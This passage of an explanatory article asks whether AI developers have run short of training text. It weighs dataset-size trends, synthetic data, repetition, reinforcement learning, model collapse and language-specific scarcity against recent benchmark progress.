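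The percentage is much weaker evidence against a shortage of text. Epoch estimated that all the text on the internet, including private messages, came to about 3,100 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 12,000 trillion bytes, or less than 0.00001% of OpenMined's total. Nearly all of the 180 zettabytes must therefore be something other than online writing, presumably data such as video, sensor readings and computer logs. Some of it would be valuable for training, but we can't tell how much from a count of bytes.

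OpenMined also counts data that a model uses after training. Many companies now let a model search their private documents when it answers a question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This can make the model far more useful to them without adding to the text available for pretraining.

But some private data would add a lot. OpenMined notes that ChatGPT's users send about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt is 50 tokens long (a guess), that is about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly half of Epoch's estimate for all the good text on the public web. A lot of it would be repetitive, and OpenAI's competitors couldn't use it.

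Medical records are harder to collect because hospitals, insurers, biobanks and patients each hold some of them. OpenMined thinks models will need these records to be of real use in health care. It accepts that developers have already taken the "low-hanging fruit" of the public web. It agrees with Sutskever that good public text is scarce, but disputes the idea that no other data is left.

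## Has the text run out, and has that slowed AI?

No developer has disclosed a training run that used nearly all the available text. The largest disclosed datasets have hardly grown since spring 2025, but AI has kept improving quickly.

In 2024 the largest datasets had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. If they had grown 2.4 times a year, as Epoch projected, they would have reached 58 to 86 trillion by 2026. Most of the figures below come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of what developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) had reported by February 2026. The last two come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026).

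| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion |
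| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 32B | K2 Team | November 2026 | 22 trillion |

Meta's Llama 4 Scout kept up with the trend, since 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 times 2.4 is 36 trillion a year later. None of the later models in the table was trained on more data than Scout. *LongCat-2.0*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, but it didn't pass Scout either, as far as Meituan has disclosed. The largest disclosed datasets are about half to two-thirds as big as the trend implied for 2026.

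Forty trillion tokens is also only about an eighth of Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion. If datasets resumed growing by a factor of 2.4 a year in December 2026, they would reach the size of that stock in a little over two years, in early 2029.

### What the totals leave out

Developers usually count every token a model sees, including repeats, but Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which takes its figures from Epoch AI, counts each piece of data only once. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens in one and a half passes, so the distinct text came to only about 4 trillion tokens. Few papers are as clear as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which lists the original tokens, the number of passes and the resulting total for each source.

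Some of the tokens aren't human writing at all. About 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens are synthetic, which leaves at most 12 trillion from people. The second half of Kimi K2.5's total mixes images with text. Even the unit varies: the developers of *Motif 3* (2026) used 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers they tried. (A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens.)

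OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish totals for their leading models, so one of them may have passed 60 trillion tokens without anyone outside knowing. They also have more computing power than most open-weight developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. By the formula C = 6ND, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule prescribes less than 6 trillion for that budget, if one counts only the parameters in use. Doubling the text would have doubled the computing required. The flat totals in the table could therefore reflect a shortage of computing power as easily as a shortage of text.

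### What happened with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without saying how much text it had used, so the predicted 60 to 100 trillion tokens can't be checked directly. But Villalobos had assumed that OpenAI would follow the trend in computing, and it didn't. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, says that continuing the trend would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, which is close to what the Chinchilla rule implies for 60 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI probably used less computing for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, the model before it.

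The reason was a change in post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to reason and to be useful. Developers had typically used 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining computing. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training.

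Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenth of the computing needs about a third of the text, so 60 to 100 trillion tokens would fall to 19 to 32 trillion. OpenAI may have used much more, since a company can train a small model on far more text than the rule calls for with a modest amount of computing. The prediction for GPT-5 therefore remains untested.

A shortage of text doesn't seem to have driven the decision. Epoch AI attributed it mainly to competition, which left OpenAI too little time to work out how to do the new post-training on a larger model. Post-training data may also have been scarce, because good problems take time to design. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to bigger runs with GPT-6, though it thought a lack of good pretraining data could be one obstacle.

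### Getting more from the same text

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating data up to four times improved a model almost as much as new data would have, but the benefit of further repetition faded.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how far a developer could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over that text caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen. Larger models didn't help much, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

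The main fix was stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, models kept improving as they grew. The researchers then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which helped further. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combination, even with unlimited computing. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but they could train one small model to imitate a group of eight and keep 83% of the gain from averaging.

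Two hundred million tokens is about a hundred-thousandth of the K2 Team's dataset. Kim and colleagues tested larger amounts and predict that the gain will persist, but nobody has shown this with trillions of tokens. If the gain did persist at that scale, and developers could afford it, the effective stock of text would be about five times larger and they would take almost two years longer to use it all.

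DeepSeek's two V4 models provide better evidence, at full scale, that a bigger model can learn more from nearly the same text. DeepSeek trained the smaller one, with 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens, and the larger one on 33 trillion. Before post-training, the smaller model correctly answered 30.1% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and the larger one 55.2%. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, they scored almost the same, 86.9% and 87.5%. So the extra parameters helped a lot with remembering facts but, at least on BBH, very little with reasoning.

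Developers can also have a model rewrite good text, so that the next model trains on the same facts in different words. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's researchers gave the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" as a reason to learn more from each token. They rewrote factual text one chunk at a time and turned mathematics into something like study notes, as the blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains. An early version of the model scored about 24% on a test of factual questions after ten passes through the original text, and about 29% after one pass through ten different rewritings.

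Training on synthetic text soon became routine. Seetharaman had interviewed the founder of DatologyAI about getting more out of existing text, and the company later prepared the data for Arcee's Trinity Large. The mixture drew on more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text.

But ordinary web text still matters, perhaps more for large models than for small ones. The K2 Team compared three mixtures of data and predicted that the best one for a model of 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. Mathematics and instruction data helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more useful as the model grew. The predicted difference at 32 billion parameters was only about two points on average.

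### Learning from problems instead of text

Reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning training that Epoch pointed to in 2025, works by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. A checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

If a model makes 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at a 100-token problem (invented but realistic numbers), it has 160,000 tokens to learn from, and a person had to write only the 100 in the problem. In pretraining, people have to write every token that isn't synthetic. The checker also adds information that the model's own writing lacks, namely whether the answer was right. This gets around the objection JustisMills raised in 2024, that a language model can't tell whether it has won.

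A model learns almost nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, so the problems can't be too hard for it. DeepSeek has tried to extend the method to tasks without a single right answer. Its researchers write scoring guides for these tasks and train the model to grade attempts as well as make them. They say this requires only a small, varied set of human judgements.

Good training problems can also run short. Meituan's researchers wrote in *LongCat Flash Chat* that hard, high-quality problems for training agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were scarce, so they built a system of models to generate them.

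### Does synthetic data make models collapse?

The Wall Street Journal article warned that synthetic data could cause "crippling malfunctions". Training on synthetic data can indeed make models lose information. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the second model never learns the fact and can't pass it on to a third. Over many generations, rare material disappears and common material takes its place.

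Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training each version of a small language model on text from the version before. When they gave the ninth version a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In its survey of the subject, *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that the researchers distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare material, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data.

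But developers don't throw away their human text each time they train a model. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this point in a reply the same year. In a simple statistical model, they showed that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the new data is added to the old, the multiplier is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error rises a little and then levels off. A proof in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points the same way: for data that follows a bell curve, collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data replaces all the real data, but keeping even 1% of the real data changes the picture.

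Other researchers are more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can start model collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "collapse" to mean different things. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a collapsed model as one that does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. A model could meet that definition without producing nonsense, and still be better than its predecessor. The comparison is also of limited interest to a company that has no more natural data to buy.

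The K2 Team's results are hard to reconcile with the article's warning. Nearly half of its 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, and its models are competitive with strong open-weight models of similar size. Synthetic text "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns" at that scale, so the team varied its prompts in billions of combinations and based some of the writing on documents from the web. It checked for repetition by compressing the synthetic text, since repetitive text compresses further than varied text.

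The team didn't check most of the answers. It reasoned that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that throwing out such solutions would reduce variety.

None of this tests what happens after ten generations of models trained on a web full of AI writing. DeepSeek takes that risk seriously enough to filter mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data.

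### Where text really is scarce

Website owners have made a lot of text harder to get. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits training data, found that in the year to 2024 new restrictions on crawlers had put at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, off limits. For C4's most important and best-maintained sources, the share was at least 28%. Old copies remain in archives, so the restrictions mostly keep developers from new writing, and a crawler can ignore them. Fees are harder to avoid. Reddit charges millions of dollars for access to its data, according to Quartz.

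Quartz also reports that AI developers would gain 450 trillion tokens if 100 million people handed over their data from five online platforms. That is 4.5 million tokens per person, or about 36 long books, so most of it would have to be records of what people clicked and watched. This data would be useful for some purposes but a poor replacement for good prose.

The shortage is worse in some languages. *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English. Epoch estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, so fewer than 7 trillion would be Chinese, and perhaps 1 to 3 trillion of those would be good enough to train on. A lot of Chinese writing is on closed platforms such as WeChat, whose owners don't share it with outside developers, and publishers have begun to ban AI training. In June 2026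 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

Yet Chinese companies developed most of the recent models in the table above. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, and what a model learns in one language evidently helps it in others. A lack of Chinese text probably harms a model's knowledge of China more than its general ability.

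In July 2026 Will Depue of OpenAI called for data collection on a huge scale in *A Stargate for Data*, named after the company's programme of giant data centres. His proposal is a sign that at least some people in the industry expect data to need the kind of investment that computing already gets.

### Has progress slowed?

In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

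An increase of that size in 13 months rules out the idea that AI stopped improving when good public text became scarce. It is much weaker evidence about whether the text has run out. Anthropic hasn't published the size of its dataset, so Claude Fable 5.2 may have learned from far more text than earlier models or from about the same amount. Completing a freelance project also depends on skills that reinforcement learning can teach, such as using software and noticing mistakes, and a model could improve at those for years without new human writing. Progress might have been faster with unlimited text, but benchmark scores can't show whether it would have been.
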